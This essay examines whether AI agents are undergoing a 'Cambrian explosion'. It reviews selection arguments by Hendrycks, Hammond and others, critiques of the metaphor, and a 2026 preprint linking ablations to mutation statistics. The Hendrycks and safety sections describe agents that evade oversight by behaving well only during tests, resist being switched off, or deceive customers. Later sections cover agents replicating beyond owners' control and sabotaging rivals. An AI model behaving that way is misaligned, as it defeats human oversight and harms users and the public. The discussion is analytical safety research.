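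Agents might also improve faster than animals do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later agents inherit what earlier ones learned. In the example, the agent that cut its costs could give its copies written instructions for doing the same. The preprint adds agent-directed evolution, in which agents control how much effort goes into the search for improvements. An agent could then spend part of its $100 surplus on experiments instead of saving it all for a copy.

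The argument is weakest on who gets the surplus. Most people who own a profitable agent would keep the $100 a month for themselves, and the population would stay at one. The argument works only if the owner wants the agent to multiply or the agent has no effective owner. Hu and Rong's cryptography might let an agent with its own wallet keep running after its owner lost the keys or died. But the agent would still need a base model, and a company that sells access to one can close the account.

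The example also leaves open how the cheaper agent saved its $20. Its copies take over the market whether it wrote tidier code or stopped checking its work for mistakes that clients rarely notice.

### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish agents

Hendrycks (2023) gave the first full statement of this worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armed forces compete and competition weakens their safety measures. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

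He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no malice or even intention. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out.

Hendrycks's argument requires only that each generation of AI resemble the one before, not that agents earn money or copy themselves. Companies ensure this resemblance when they update a product, reuse training data or imitate a rival. His example is the web browser. Chrome won users from Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design spread even though no browser reproduced. The first premise is therefore much easier to satisfy than in Hu and Rong's scenario.

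His example of two corporate agents illustrates the second premise. One follows the rule "don't break the law", and the other follows "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first cannot, so on average it performs better and more companies adopt it. Similarly, an agent that people find hard to switch off tends to stay on, and one that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

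Hendrycks supports the general point with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures how far successors differ from their parents.

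Suppose 10 of 100 agents have the weaker rule, and each leaves 1.2 successors on average while the others leave 1. Their share rises from 10 per cent to about 11.8 per cent in one generation, and the first term accounts for the whole rise. But if developers find and retrain 15 per cent of the successors that inherit the weaker rule, the second term cancels the first and the share stays at 10 per cent. Whether selfishness spreads therefore depends on how large its advantage is and how much of it people correct. Hendrycks accepts that the intensity of selection is the open question, but he expects it to be high because AI generations may be short and competition fierce.

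Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that lead animals to cooperate would also protect people from AIs. Reciprocity, or returning favours, works only while people have something to offer, and he thinks far more capable AIs would need little from us. Kin selection favours helping relatives when their relatedness exceeds the helper's loss divided by the relative's gain. Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but the mistake doesn't affect his argument. People are more closely related to cows than to AIs, so kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another. AI-only groups would also outcompete mixed groups if the human members slowed the mixed groups down.

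Hendrycks also doesn't rely on intelligence alone to make AIs safe. For that to work, there would have to be moral truths that reason can discover, those truths would have to be good for people, and AIs would have to act on them. He thinks any of these could be true but that it would be foolish to bet on all of them.

Hendrycks proposes that developers design better training objectives, including one that uses a simulated "moral parliament", in which representatives of different ethical theories bargain over what the agent should do. He also suggests giving an agent an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and using tools that inspect the network for deception. But an agent might behave well only during tests, just as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only when their software detected a test. Hendrycks therefore also wants government regulation and a "Leviathan",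 a coalition of cooperating AIs that restrains the selfish ones, though he admits that such a coalition might turn against people.

He ends with three suggestions. The first is more research on AI safety. The second is to avoid giving AIs rights for several decades, and to avoid building AIs that can suffer, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems survive. The third is for companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to remove the competitive pressure.

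Hendrycks's argument depends heavily on how he defines selfishness. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard a spreadsheet that replaces a clerk is selfish too, and it is easy to agree that selection favours selfishness of this kind. The catastrophic outcomes require deception, resistance to being switched off or the pursuit of power, and each of these needs separate evidence that selection favours it. Hendrycks gives plausible reasons for each, but in 2023 he had few examples from real AI products.

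### Selection pressures among interacting agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat selection as one of seven factors that can make groups of agents dangerous. They think the most important selection pressure on today's leading systems is training, which adjusts a network to score better on some objective. Users and developers also select among agents after release by keeping those that perform well and discarding the rest, and they say this could become more relevant in future.

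They warn in particular about selecting agents on relative performance. Suppose a trading agent can either earn $10 while its rival also earns $10, or earn $8 while its rival earns $2. A company that keeps the agent with the highest earnings favours the first strategy, while one that keeps whichever agent beats its rival favours the second. The second strategy is spiteful, because the agent gives up $2 to cost its rival $8.

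Agents that adapt to one another can also develop abilities their designers didn't ask for. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which agents trained on a simple game of hide and seek learned to use tools and coordinate. This was a real arms race, although inside a training run that people had designed.

Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) that is directly relevant to Hendrycks's second premise. Populations of agents running on Claude, GPT-4 or Gemini played a repeated social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. Successful strategies could pass to the next generation. The Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. The GPT-4 agents started at about 70 per cent and declined, and the Gemini agents often fell below 60 per cent.

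The same selection pressure had different effects on different base models and did not always favour selfishness. The models are now old, and Vallinder and Hughes ran each one only five times. The result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the agents were cooperating with other agents on the same base model. Hendrycks expects AIs to cooperate with one another but worries that they will leave people out.

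### The biologists' version

In 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, with the AI researcher Luc Steels, made a similar argument in a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish two scenarios in the abstract. In a breeder scenario, people practice artificial selection by setting the criteria and controlling reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without that control. They consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but warn that evolvable AI could escape people's control.

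They expect such evolution to be fast. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they note that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations, as *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* also notes. The technology site Stuff describes another route from the paper, which resembles horizontal transfer. A language model might predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find the code for them and add it to itself. If agents can do this, that is another reason to doubt that they would split into isolated species.

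Szathmáry warns of a new "major transition", a change in what kind of thing evolves, such as the origin of complex cells from simpler ones. He and John Maynard Smith made the term famous in a 1995 book. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years. The Cambrian explosion isn't one of them, because it multiplied the forms of many-celled animals that already existed. A major transition in AI would therefore be a more basic change than a Cambrian explosion of agents, and it need not produce much variety.

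Other biologists doubt that AI would become a separate form of life. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) asks whether people and AI could merge into a single "evolutionary individual". Agents would then be parts of a larger unit instead of a rival population.

### Safety for a population

Most safety work concerns a single system, which developers test before release and try to align with their intentions. If agents evolve, a good result for one agent is weak evidence of which agents will be common a year later. Suppose one in every 100 agents that pass testing is deceptive, and the ratio of deceptive to honest agents doubles each month. Deceptive agents will be the majority within seven months, even if no honest agent changes.

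On this view, a developer who builds a well-behaved agent has solved only part of the problem, because less well-behaved agents may outcompete it. Hammond and colleagues add that loyal agents can still cause harm when they interact. If two companies want the same contract, their agents may sabotage each other even if each is perfectly aligned with its own company.

Variety also becomes a hazard, because it can speed up adaptation. Hendrycks cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation in fitness. The many kinds of agent that Huang and others welcome would give selection more variation to act on. But competition in a crowded population may also restrain some of the stranger dangers. Hendrycks doubts that an AI obsessed with making paperclips, a standard example in AI safety, would compete successfully against rivals not handicapped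 by such an obsession.

Regulators would need to assess the whole agentic system, not only the base model, because a harmless model could still become part of an evolving population if its scaffold let it earn money, rent servers and launch altered copies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system, with measurable thresholds for when controls should begin.

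How much to spend on prevention depends partly on how close such populations are. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks the biologists exaggerate how near it is. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) stresses that selection under human control can domesticate AI. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

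That principle supports Rana and Singh's assessment, which would be fairly cheap, better than it supports the biologists' own main recommendation. The biologists want humans to have complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. But anyone can download and copy an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained network. Complete control would mean ending such releases and somehow recalling the copies already on people's computers.

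## The view that the comparison misleads

Boudry and the biologists disagree about how close evolving agents are, but both discuss AI in evolutionary terms. Other critics object to those terms. Some geologists think "explosion" is the wrong word for what happened in the Cambrian. If they are right, technologists have borrowed a mistaken picture of the period. Some scholars of science and technology worry that biological language makes AI systems look like independent creatures, or their spread look like an unstoppable natural process.

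### Whether the Cambrian exploded

In 2020 Beasecker, Chamberlin and colleagues, in *It's Time to Defuse the Cambrian "Explosion"*, asked geologists to stop using the phrase "Cambrian explosion" except for historical reference. They found its origin unclear. In 1944 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson wrote of "explosive evolution", meaning rapid diversification early in a lineage's history. The earliest use of "Cambrian explosion" they know of is a section heading in an experimental high-school biology course from 1961. Three years later the physicists Lloyd Berkner and Lauriston Marshall wrote of a "Cambrian evolutionary explosion", and later writers dropped "evolutionary".

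Beasecker and colleagues count the geologist Preston Cloud as an early critic. In a 1948 paper, he objected that the episode could have lasted millions of years, and joked that it probably made no loud noise. *When "Geobiology" was "Biogeology"* (2026), by Max Dresow, who writes about the history and philosophy of palaeontology, identifies Cloud as the first person to apply the idea of explosive evolution to the early Cambrian, in that same paper. Cloud believed in the burst but preferred to call it "eruptive", so the word "explosive" has been criticised for as long as the hypothesis has existed.

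Berkner and Marshall also proposed a cause, rising oxygen. The zoologist John Nursall had suggested it in 1959, but Dresow credits Berkner and Marshall's 1965 paper with making the idea widely known. The phrase thus spread among geologists along with the theory that removing a single constraint set off the burst. Half a century later, Pratt and Huang made similar arguments about robots and neural networks. By then, few palaeontologists thought oxygen was enough on its own.

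Beasecker and colleagues give several kinds of evidence for a longer build-up. Comparisons of the genes of living animals suggest that animals had a history before the Cambrian. Animals with mineral skeletons lived both before and after the period began, and the fossil and chemical records together point to a series of radiations, each building on the last. Disparity also kept growing long afterwards, as animals moved onto land. Beasecker and colleagues propose the name "Great Cambrian Biodiversification", modelled on the Great Ordovician Biodiversification Event, a later expansion of marine life. They leave off "Event" because it is redundant and suggests a short time.

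The evolutionary biologist Ariel Chipman still uses the term "Cambrian explosion" but rejects the idea of a single event. Chipman's *An increase in animal diversity was facilitated by ecologically-driven brain complexity* describes a cascade of linked events, each with numerous causes, and treats the animals of the Burgess Shale as the culmination of several phases. After the main burst, complexity increased further in a few phyla in parallel.

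A 2025 study of fossil tracks on the Ediacaran sea floor provided further evidence of an early start. In *Complex animals living millions of years before the Cambrian Explosion*, Ashworth reports that many key characteristics of the major animal groups were already in place, and suggests that the Cambrian may have been "more of a final flourish". One of the study's authors claims in AlphaGalileo's *Cambrian explosion may have occurred much earlier than previously thought* that the explosion did not happen in the Cambrian at all. That seems too strong, because the tracks are evidence of animals with slender bodies and a front and back end, and an animal can have that shape without belonging to any modern phylum.

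Many specialists still defend the older picture. *The Latest Ediacaran Wormworld Fauna* (2016), which appeared in the same journal as the call to drop the word, describes the diversification of most animal phyla as geologically rapid. Palaeontology Online's *Patterns in Palaeontology* emphasises that unambiguous evidence of almost all the major modern groups appears during the explosion. It also places the first shells there, which is slightly oversimplified, given the Ediacaran skeletons that Beasecker and colleagues cite. Mangano and Buatois (2020) trace the dispute to opposing attitudes to fossils. Some researchers take the abrupt appearance of animals in the rocks as a real event, while others think it mostly reflects when animals became easy to preserve.

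Molecular clocks offer a way to check, by using the genetic differences between two lineages to estimate when they split. Suppose a gene in two separate lineages becomes 1 per cent more different every 10 million years. If the two versions now differ by 6 per cent, the lineages split about 60 million years ago. But if the gene changes twice as fast, they split only 30 million years ago, so an error in the rate produces a proportional error in the date.

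*Beyond "Rocks versus Clocks"* (Dresow and Valde, 2026) describes how much estimates of when the main animal groups split have changed. In 1995 a fragile consensus was forming around a rapid Cambrian event, and *Time* magazine reported that life had changed the planet "almost overnight". A year later a study dated the split between the two main branches of bilaterians, one leading to insects and snails and the other to vertebrates, to between 1.0 and 1.2 billion years ago. The method was rough, and single genes gave dates from about 800 million to 1.6 billion years ago. By 2024 better methods had moved the estimate to between 575 and 558 million years ago. If the burst ended about 515 million years ago, the whole process took 43 to 60 million years, compared with at least 485 million on the 1996 dates.

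The 2024 result helps defenders of the term, but it depends on the fossils. Modern clocks require researchers to set a minimum and a maximum age for each group. The oldest accepted fossil gives the minimum. The maximum comes from older rocks that would probably have preserved the group if it had existed but contain no trace of it. Earlier studies set generous maximums to allow for doubtful fossils, such as chemical traces that might have come from sponges. The 2024 team left out this evidence because algae are a likelier source. Dresow and Valde point out that leaving out a doubtful fossil would make the dates too young if the fossil turned out to be genuine. Even the new dates put the split well before the Cambrian, so both sides can claim some support.

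A slower Cambrian diversification most weakens versions of the analogy in which a single change triggers the whole process. It does little to weaken an account in which several constraints on agents eased in turn, and a drawn-out cascade may even fit that account better. The part of the comparison that matters most for disparity also remains, since Beasecker and colleagues agree that the Cambrian diversification was unique because of "all those new body plans". People who compare agents to the Cambrian would still have to show that agents are structurally diverse, whatever they call the process.

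People who draw the analogy would also have to say which part of the Cambrian explosion they mean. Smith and Harper (2013), in *Causes of the Cambrian Explosion*, ask whether the term refers to the first appearance of animal groups, their diversification, the emergence of modern marine food webs, or all of these. For agents, the counterparts would be the first working products, a growing number of kinds of agent, and a market in which agents depend on one another. AutoGPT provided the first of these in 2023, but the appearance of a working product is by itself a weak reason to talk of an explosion.

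### Agents without makers

Even an accurate picture of the Cambrian could mislead people about AI if it led them to treat agents as animals. In *Darwin in the machine*, Nugen (2025) examines how researchers use evolutionary language in three fields: evolutionary computing, in which programmers generate many candidate solutions and keep the best; Artificial Life, the field of Ray's Tierra; and existential risk, the study of threats to humanity's survival. Nugen accepts that evolution has long given AI researchers useful ideas for designing algorithms. But she objects to stories that portray AI as a non-human species under the same evolutionary pressures as organisms, because they make AI systems seem like separate individuals that act on their own.

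An agent usually depends on several groups: one company trains the base model, another writes the scaffold, and a customer sets the goal. Suppose a company tests 50 versions of a sales agent and keeps the one that sells the most, which happens to mislead customers. It would fit the facts to say either that the agent evolved to deceive people or that the company kept a deceptive version because it sold more, but only the second description identifies someone a regulator could question.

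News coverage of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's 2026 paper is a fair test of Nugen's claim. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports that AI systems and humanity already share resources such as energy, computing power and data, and that an efficiently self-replicating system would "sooner or later" divert resources people need to survive. This makes AI systems and humanity sound like two species competing for resources. As Nugen would predict, it leaves out the companies that buy electricity for AI systems. Those companies currently compete with other customers for the supply, which governments can tax, ration or refuse.

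But the second half of the passage is about a system that copies itself, possibly against its owner's wishes. If that happened, it would be accurate to say that the system itself was taking the resources. The passage moves from "already", which refers to the present, to a scenario in which people have lost control, and a reader who misses this shift could conclude that agents compete for electricity today.

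*Darwin's LLMs*, a Substack essay by bturtel, criticises discussions of AI for fixating on what a few powerful actors decide, such as which capabilities Anthropic will prioritise or what safety tests Congress will require. It focuses instead on natural selection as a force that acts "independently of our best intentions". Nugen's critique applies here too, but the essay shifts attention away from companies deliberately, arguing that their intentions matter less than people assume.

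Evolutionary language is useful for explaining results that follow from many people's choices although nobody chose them. For example, 20 companies might each buy the cheapest agent that can pass a short test. If checking work costs money and the test doesn't detect carelessness, most will end up with a careless agent, though none of them wants one. Investigating any single company would miss the cause, which is a bad test combined with pressure on price. Explaining the result in evolutionary terms doesn't require anyone to think of the agents as creatures.

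Evolutionary language can even direct attention back to the designers, as the term "artificial selection" does to the breeder. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on benchmarks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat it as a step towards evolution in an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies in evolutionary terms that human designers set the selective pressures, because they set all the benchmarks for coding ability.

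Nugen's objection is therefore strongest against loose uses of evolutionary language, which say that an agent "adapts" or "competes" without mentioning the people who built, bought or copied it. Her recommendations leave room for more careful uses. She asks researchers to think about the limits of evolutionary analogies, balancing creative inspiration with scientific caution, and to work across disciplines against misinformation. That misinformation can concern biology as well as AI, since someone who learns about the Cambrian from an article on chatbots is unlikely to learn about the Ediacaran build-up that preceded it.

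### Whether the image makes agents look unstoppable

Beasecker and colleagues suggest that perhaps the best reason to drop "explosion" is its effect outside geology. Opponents of evolution adopted the phrase early, including in a 1967 book, and still present the Cambrian as a mystery that refutes Darwin. This shows that people can use a vivid phrase to support an argument its inventors never intended. It is weaker evidence that the phrase changes minds, since people who write tracts against evolution had presumably already rejected the theory.

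One political worry is that the comparison could make laws to slow the spread of AI agents seem pointless, since nobody could have regulated the Cambrian explosion. The comparison also suggests that the outcome will be good for us, because our ancestors were among the animals that emerged from the explosion. Both associations suit companies that sell agents or chips. Announcing a plan to put a billion agents to work invites questions about safety and liability, but a company can make the same plan sound like a natural event by calling it a Cambrian explosion.

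Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* makes a broader version of this case. The blog attributes the early metaphors for generative AI mainly to technology companies, marketers and enthusiasts, who described chatbots as oracles, assistants and Swiss army knives. It argues that the choice of metaphor affects who seems responsible. Calling AI a personal assistant makes using it wisely look like the user's job, whereas metaphors about social power direct attention to institutions. In a copyright dispute, a lawyer could compare AI to a brain to argue that training it on books resembles reading and needs no permission, or to a paintbrush to argue that the person who uses it should own the picture.

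The blog also reports a shift from hype to criticism between 2024 and 2025, but its evidence is weak. The author compiled both lists of metaphors with Claude's help, taking the 2024 list from public discussion and the 2025 list from academic papers. Academic papers often criticise technology, so the change of source could explain much of the shift. Palaeontologists face the same problem when a sudden change in the fossil record might only reflect a change in what the rocks preserved.

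The blog also argues that vague metaphors let people project their own concerns onto them, while specific ones make it possible to discuss particular harms. "Cambrian explosion" is vague enough that an investor may think of growth and a security researcher of predators, and both can accept the phrase without agreeing with each other. In early 2023, The Algorithmic Bridge's *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors* complained that popular comparisons had become signs of allegiance. Its main example was "stochastic parrot", a critical label for language models that began as a useful point about how they generate text but ended up mostly showing which side the speaker was on.

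None of this shows whether a metaphor changes people's judgement, but experiments can test this. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people use a conversational agent that a hidden person controlled. They introduced the agent with different metaphors, so that some participants expected high competence and others low. Participants who expected low competence rated the agent better afterwards. In a separate study, metaphors that implied more competence made people more eager to try the agent. Grand metaphors may therefore help to sell AI at first but leave buyers disappointed.

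However, metaphors may affect people's policy views. In a 2011 experiment, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people the same crime statistics for an imaginary city but called crime either a beast or a virus. Those who read "beast" were more likely to propose tougher policing, by somewhat under 20 percentage points. Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect in a 2014 follow-up, so it may be fragile. Researchers could run a similar test for AI by giving two groups the same figures on the growth of agents, mentioning a Cambrian explosion to only one, and asking both whether governments could slow that growth. If the answers were the same, the political objection would be much weaker.

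The reasoning also has a gap, because people often try to control natural processes, as when they vaccinate against epidemics or inspect cargo for invasive species. TechRadar quotes Szathmáry as warning that a new major transition may come "if we fail to act", so for him the evolutionary comparison is a reason to intervene early. Hendrycks likewise uses evolutionary language to argue for restraint. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, find his argument unconvincing as it stands because of how he applies the theory. They point out that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, an objection that gentler wording wouldn't answer.

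Ali Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, uses the Cambrian image as a warning. In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), he wants to prevent "a Cambrian-like explosion of machine agency". He doesn't think today's systems have the kind of agency that worries him. Organisms gather energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, he argues, whereas current systems pursue only the goals people assign to them. But bacteria and slime moulds acted on their own behalf long before anything could think, so machines might do so without being very intelligent.

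He therefore proposes engineering standards that would ban AI systems from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings, worldwide energy audits to detect emerging agency, and containment measures borrowed from epidemiology. His proposals show that the Cambrian analogy need not discourage regulation. The ban on harvesting would barely affect commercial agents, though, because they run in data centres on electricity that companies buy. The energy audits would matter more for those agents, and would have to start with the companies' electricity bills.

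## Whether AI designs have spread at the pace and in the pattern of a radiation

Few people on either side of this argument have tried to test it with data. Theodor Spiro, an independent researcher, did so in an April 2026 preprint. He compared changes in neural network designs with mutations in organisms, and the growth in the number of designs with the growth of animal groups in the fossil record. He concluded that AI and biology follow the same statistical laws.

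His data describe only architectures, which are one feature of base models. An architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections inside a neural network. The data don't cover scaffolds, tools or memory, so even a perfect match with the Cambrian would not show whether agents have diversified.

### Treating a removed part as a mutation

A distribution of fitness effects records how many mutations help, harm or make no difference, and by how much. Domingo-Calap, Cuevas and Sanjuán (2009), in *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages*, measured part of this distribution for Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. They made 42 versions of the virus, each with a random change to a single letter of its genome. About 29 per cent of the changes were lethal, and the rest reduced fitness by 10 per cent on average.

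AI researchers do something similar when they run an ablation, which removes or changes one part of a model while everything else stays the same. Spiro treats the resulting change in performance as the fitness effect of a mutation:

Δ = (ablated score − baseline score) / |baseline score|

If a network labels 80 per cent of images correctly and 76 per cent after losing one component, Δ is −0.05 and the ablation counts as harmful.

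Spiro gathered 935 ablations from 161 papers published between 2014 and 2024. He selected 140 himself from landmark papers and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet extract the other 795. In 568 of the ablations, which he calls major, researchers had removed a whole component. Of these, 68 per cent were harmful, 19 per cent neutral and 13 per cent beneficial. He puts the beneficial share for organisms at 1 to 6 per cent and attributes the difference to the advantage of directed search over blind mutation.

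### What the 13 per cent measures

That explanation has the logic backwards. An ablation removes part of a finished design, so if the network improves, the designers had included something that made it worse. To measure the advantage of directed search, Spiro would need to know what share of the changes engineers tried, including those they abandoned, were improvements. Published ablations are a poor substitute because researchers mostly run them to show that a new component is useful. Spiro acknowledges that published ablations may overrepresent successful architectures.

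A high share of beneficial changes could also mean that AI architectures are less refined than organisms. A network design a few years old has had much less time to lose its useless parts than flies have. *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* explains that the less fit an organism is to begin with, the larger the share of mutations that improve it. In the simulations in *Phenotypic effect of mutations in evolving populations of RNA molecules*, the ratio of helpful to harmful mutations also depended strongly on how optimised the population already was.

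The way the data were collected is also a problem. None of the 140 cases Spiro chose by hand was beneficial, compared with 15.3 per cent of those the language model extracted, so all of the roughly 122 beneficial cases come from the automated part. Spiro thinks his own selection was biased against such cases and that automation reduced the bias. He could be right, because landmark papers tend to report components that work. But a language model might also misread a table. If removing a component raises a network's error rate from 5 to 6 per cent, the formula gives +0.2, which would be wrongly recorded as an improvement by anyone who forgot that lower error rates are better. Spiro has released the data, so two people could check the 122 cases against the original papers in a few days.

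The biological figures are uncertain too. Spiro reports that 5 per cent of mutations in the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* are beneficial, citing *Inferring the distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* by Böndel, Kraemer and colleagues (2019). They crossed algae carrying known mutations with an unmutated ancestor and measured how fast 1,526 of the resulting lines grew. One of their statistical models gives a beneficial share of about 5 per cent, but two others give 48 and 84 per cent. They were sceptical of the highest figure, because the direction of tiny effects is easy to get wrong. Among mutations that changed fitness by more than 1 per cent, about one in six was beneficial, which is a larger share than Spiro found in AI.

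A second experiment, on another strain of the alga, gave an even higher share. In *The distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, Böndel, Samuels and colleagues (2022) let populations compete for about 60 generations and tracked 254 mutations. As many became more common as became rarer. Mutations that would be harmful in nature may help in the laboratory, which is a simpler environment than the one the algae evolved in. An AI benchmark is also a simple environment, so these experiments are a reasonable comparison for AI, and they weaken the claim that 13 per cent is unusually high.

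Spiro's figures for mice and humans raise similar doubts. *Evidence for Pervasive Adaptive Protein Evolution in Wild Mice*, Spiro's source for the mouse, fits a curve to harmful mutations only, so the curve cannot show what share of mutations are beneficial. For humans, Spiro lists 55 per cent of mutations as harmful, but *Assessing the Evolutionary Impact of Amino Acid Mutations in the Human Genome* predicts that 27 to 29 per cent of mutations that alter a protein are neutral or nearly so, and that nearly all the rest are harmful, which puts the harmful share above 70 per cent.

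Spiro considers gene knock-outs, which delete a whole gene, the closest counterpart to removing a component. *Systematic Phenotyping of a Large-Scale Candida glabrata Deletion Collection* reports that about 80 per cent of 503 yeast mutants grew at close to the average rate, 14 per cent grew worse and 7 per cent better. Most of these deletions therefore made little difference, whereas most of Spiro's major ablations were harmful. The yeast figures leave out genes the cell cannot live without, but they give little reason to think that ablations and deletions follow a shared law.

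Removing one part at a time also does not show how parts interact. Four minor design choices found in the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families of language model do little damage individually, but combining three or more can reduce performance on long texts by up to 47 per cent. In unfinished work on a small language model, Spiro finds that removing two components together often does more harm than expected from removing each one alone.

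### How close the curves are

Spiro's claim of a universal law relies on the shape of the distribution as well as these percentages. The AI effects follow a Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve, so extreme effects are more common. He compares this shape with the biological ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The distance is 0.07 for the fruit fly, meaning that the share of cases below any given value differs by at most seven percentage points, and 0.09 for baker's yeast.

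But he had measurements of individual mutations for only two of his eight biological cases, a virus and a single gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. For the others, including the fly and the yeast, he generated artificial data from published summaries. His two closest matches are therefore between real AI results and curves he built from formulas. He also rescaled each data set to the same average and spread before comparing them. If one set of effects runs from −40 to +10 per cent and another from −4 to +1 per cent, rescaling can make them identical, even though the effects in the first set are ten times as large.

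Spiro discloses the artificial data and says that his main conclusions depend instead on the percentages and on β, which describes the shape of the curve for harmful effects. A low β means that most effects are tiny and a few are very large. His β for major AI ablations is 0.65, compared with about 0.4 for the fly, 0.3 for the mouse and 0.2 for humans. AI is also outside the range of these three species in its share of beneficial effects. He relies on these numbers most, and they match the biological data worse than his other numbers do.

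He also describes a universal trend in which a larger share of changes is harmful in more mature systems. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* partially checks this by following twelve yeast populations as they adapt to two environments. The average mutation became more harmful in only one of the two environments.

### Logistic growth and the ceiling of 142

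To study the spread of architectures, Spiro compiled a list of 125 named designs from 2012 to 2024. He found that the cumulative total follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N(t) is the number of architectures introduced by year t, and K is the ceiling the curve approaches. The growth rate r sets the curve's steepness, and t₀ is the year in which the total reaches half of K and grows fastest. Spiro estimates K at about 142. If r were 0.5 and t₀ were 2020, the formula would give about 3 architectures in 2012, 17 in 2016, 71 in 2020 and 125 in 2024.

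In ecology, this curve describes a population that grows in proportion to its size until it runs short of food or space. Yearly growth equals rN(1 − N/K), where N is the population, r is its growth rate when small and K is the most its environment can support, so growth stops when N reaches K. Spiro likewise interprets the curve for architectures as niches filling up, first in image recognition and then in language. He reports an R² of 0.994, so the curve accounts for 99.4 per cent of the variation in the total.

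This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because a cumulative total can never fall and it smooths out differences between years. Suppose researchers had introduced exactly ten architectures every year from 2012 to 2024. The total would rise in a straight line from 10 to 130, but the best-fitting logistic curve would still have an R² of about 0.99 and a ceiling near 150. Both the close fit and the approaching limit could therefore appear in data with neither a radiation nor saturation.

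The number introduced each year is more informative. Spiro finds peaks in 2017 and 2021 and a decline afterwards, a pattern that a steady rate of ten a year would not produce. But an architecture often becomes well known only after others have used it for some years, so a list compiled soon after the period it covers will probably miss many of the latest architectures.

Spiro uses the coefficient of variation of these annual figures (their standard deviation divided by their average) to argue that architectures appear in bursts separated by quieter periods, a pattern biologists call punctuated equilibrium. He writes in the preprint that the value for AI, 0.53, falls between two comparison values, 0.79 and 2.19, but it is lower than both. By this measure, the pace was steadier in AI than in either comparison case, which counts against his argument. The mistake had apparently not been corrected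 by May 2026, when Spiro's website listed the preprint without mentioning a revision.

Spiro's comparison with fossils cannot show whether AI designs spread at the pace of a radiation. He rescaled the curves for AI, early trilobites, and mammals after the extinction of the dinosaurs so that their peaks matched in time and height. All three curves rise, peak and decline, but the rescaling removes the differences in timescale. The trilobite data cover 60 million years, about five million times as long as the AI data.

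Even that shared pattern isn't specific to the Cambrian explosion. The diversification of mammals after the dinosaurs is a standard case of adaptive radiation within an existing body plan, and trilobites are a single group of arthropods, so neither curve includes the appearance of many phyla. A list of 125 names also measures diversity (how many kinds there are) rather than disparity (how much they differ).

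### Architectures since 2024

If 142 is a real ceiling and researchers had introduced 125 architectures by the end of 2024, only 17 more could follow. The list below is far from complete, but it already includes 18 from 2025 and early 2026.

| What is distinctive about the design | Examples |
|---|---|
| Looks back only at selected parts of the earlier text | Native Sparse Attention, Mixture of Block Attention, DeepSeek Sparse Attention |
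| Keeps earlier text in a compressed memory | RWKV-7, Mamba-3, MesaNet, Atlas, Hope, Log-Linear Attention, Kimi Linear |
| Fills in many words together instead of one at a time | LLaDA, Block Diffusion |
| Passes information repeatedly through the same parts | Hierarchical Reasoning Model, Tiny Recursive Model, Mixture-of-Recursions, Continuous Thought Machine |
| Learns its own way of dividing up text | H-Net |
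| Improves an answer by lowering a learned score | Energy-Based Transformers |

Spiro might not accept all of these. LLaDA, for example, is structured much like an ordinary language model and differs mainly in how it learns and generates text. Several of the compressed-memory designs are also closely related. But his list consists of named architectures, and by that standard the ceiling already looks too low.

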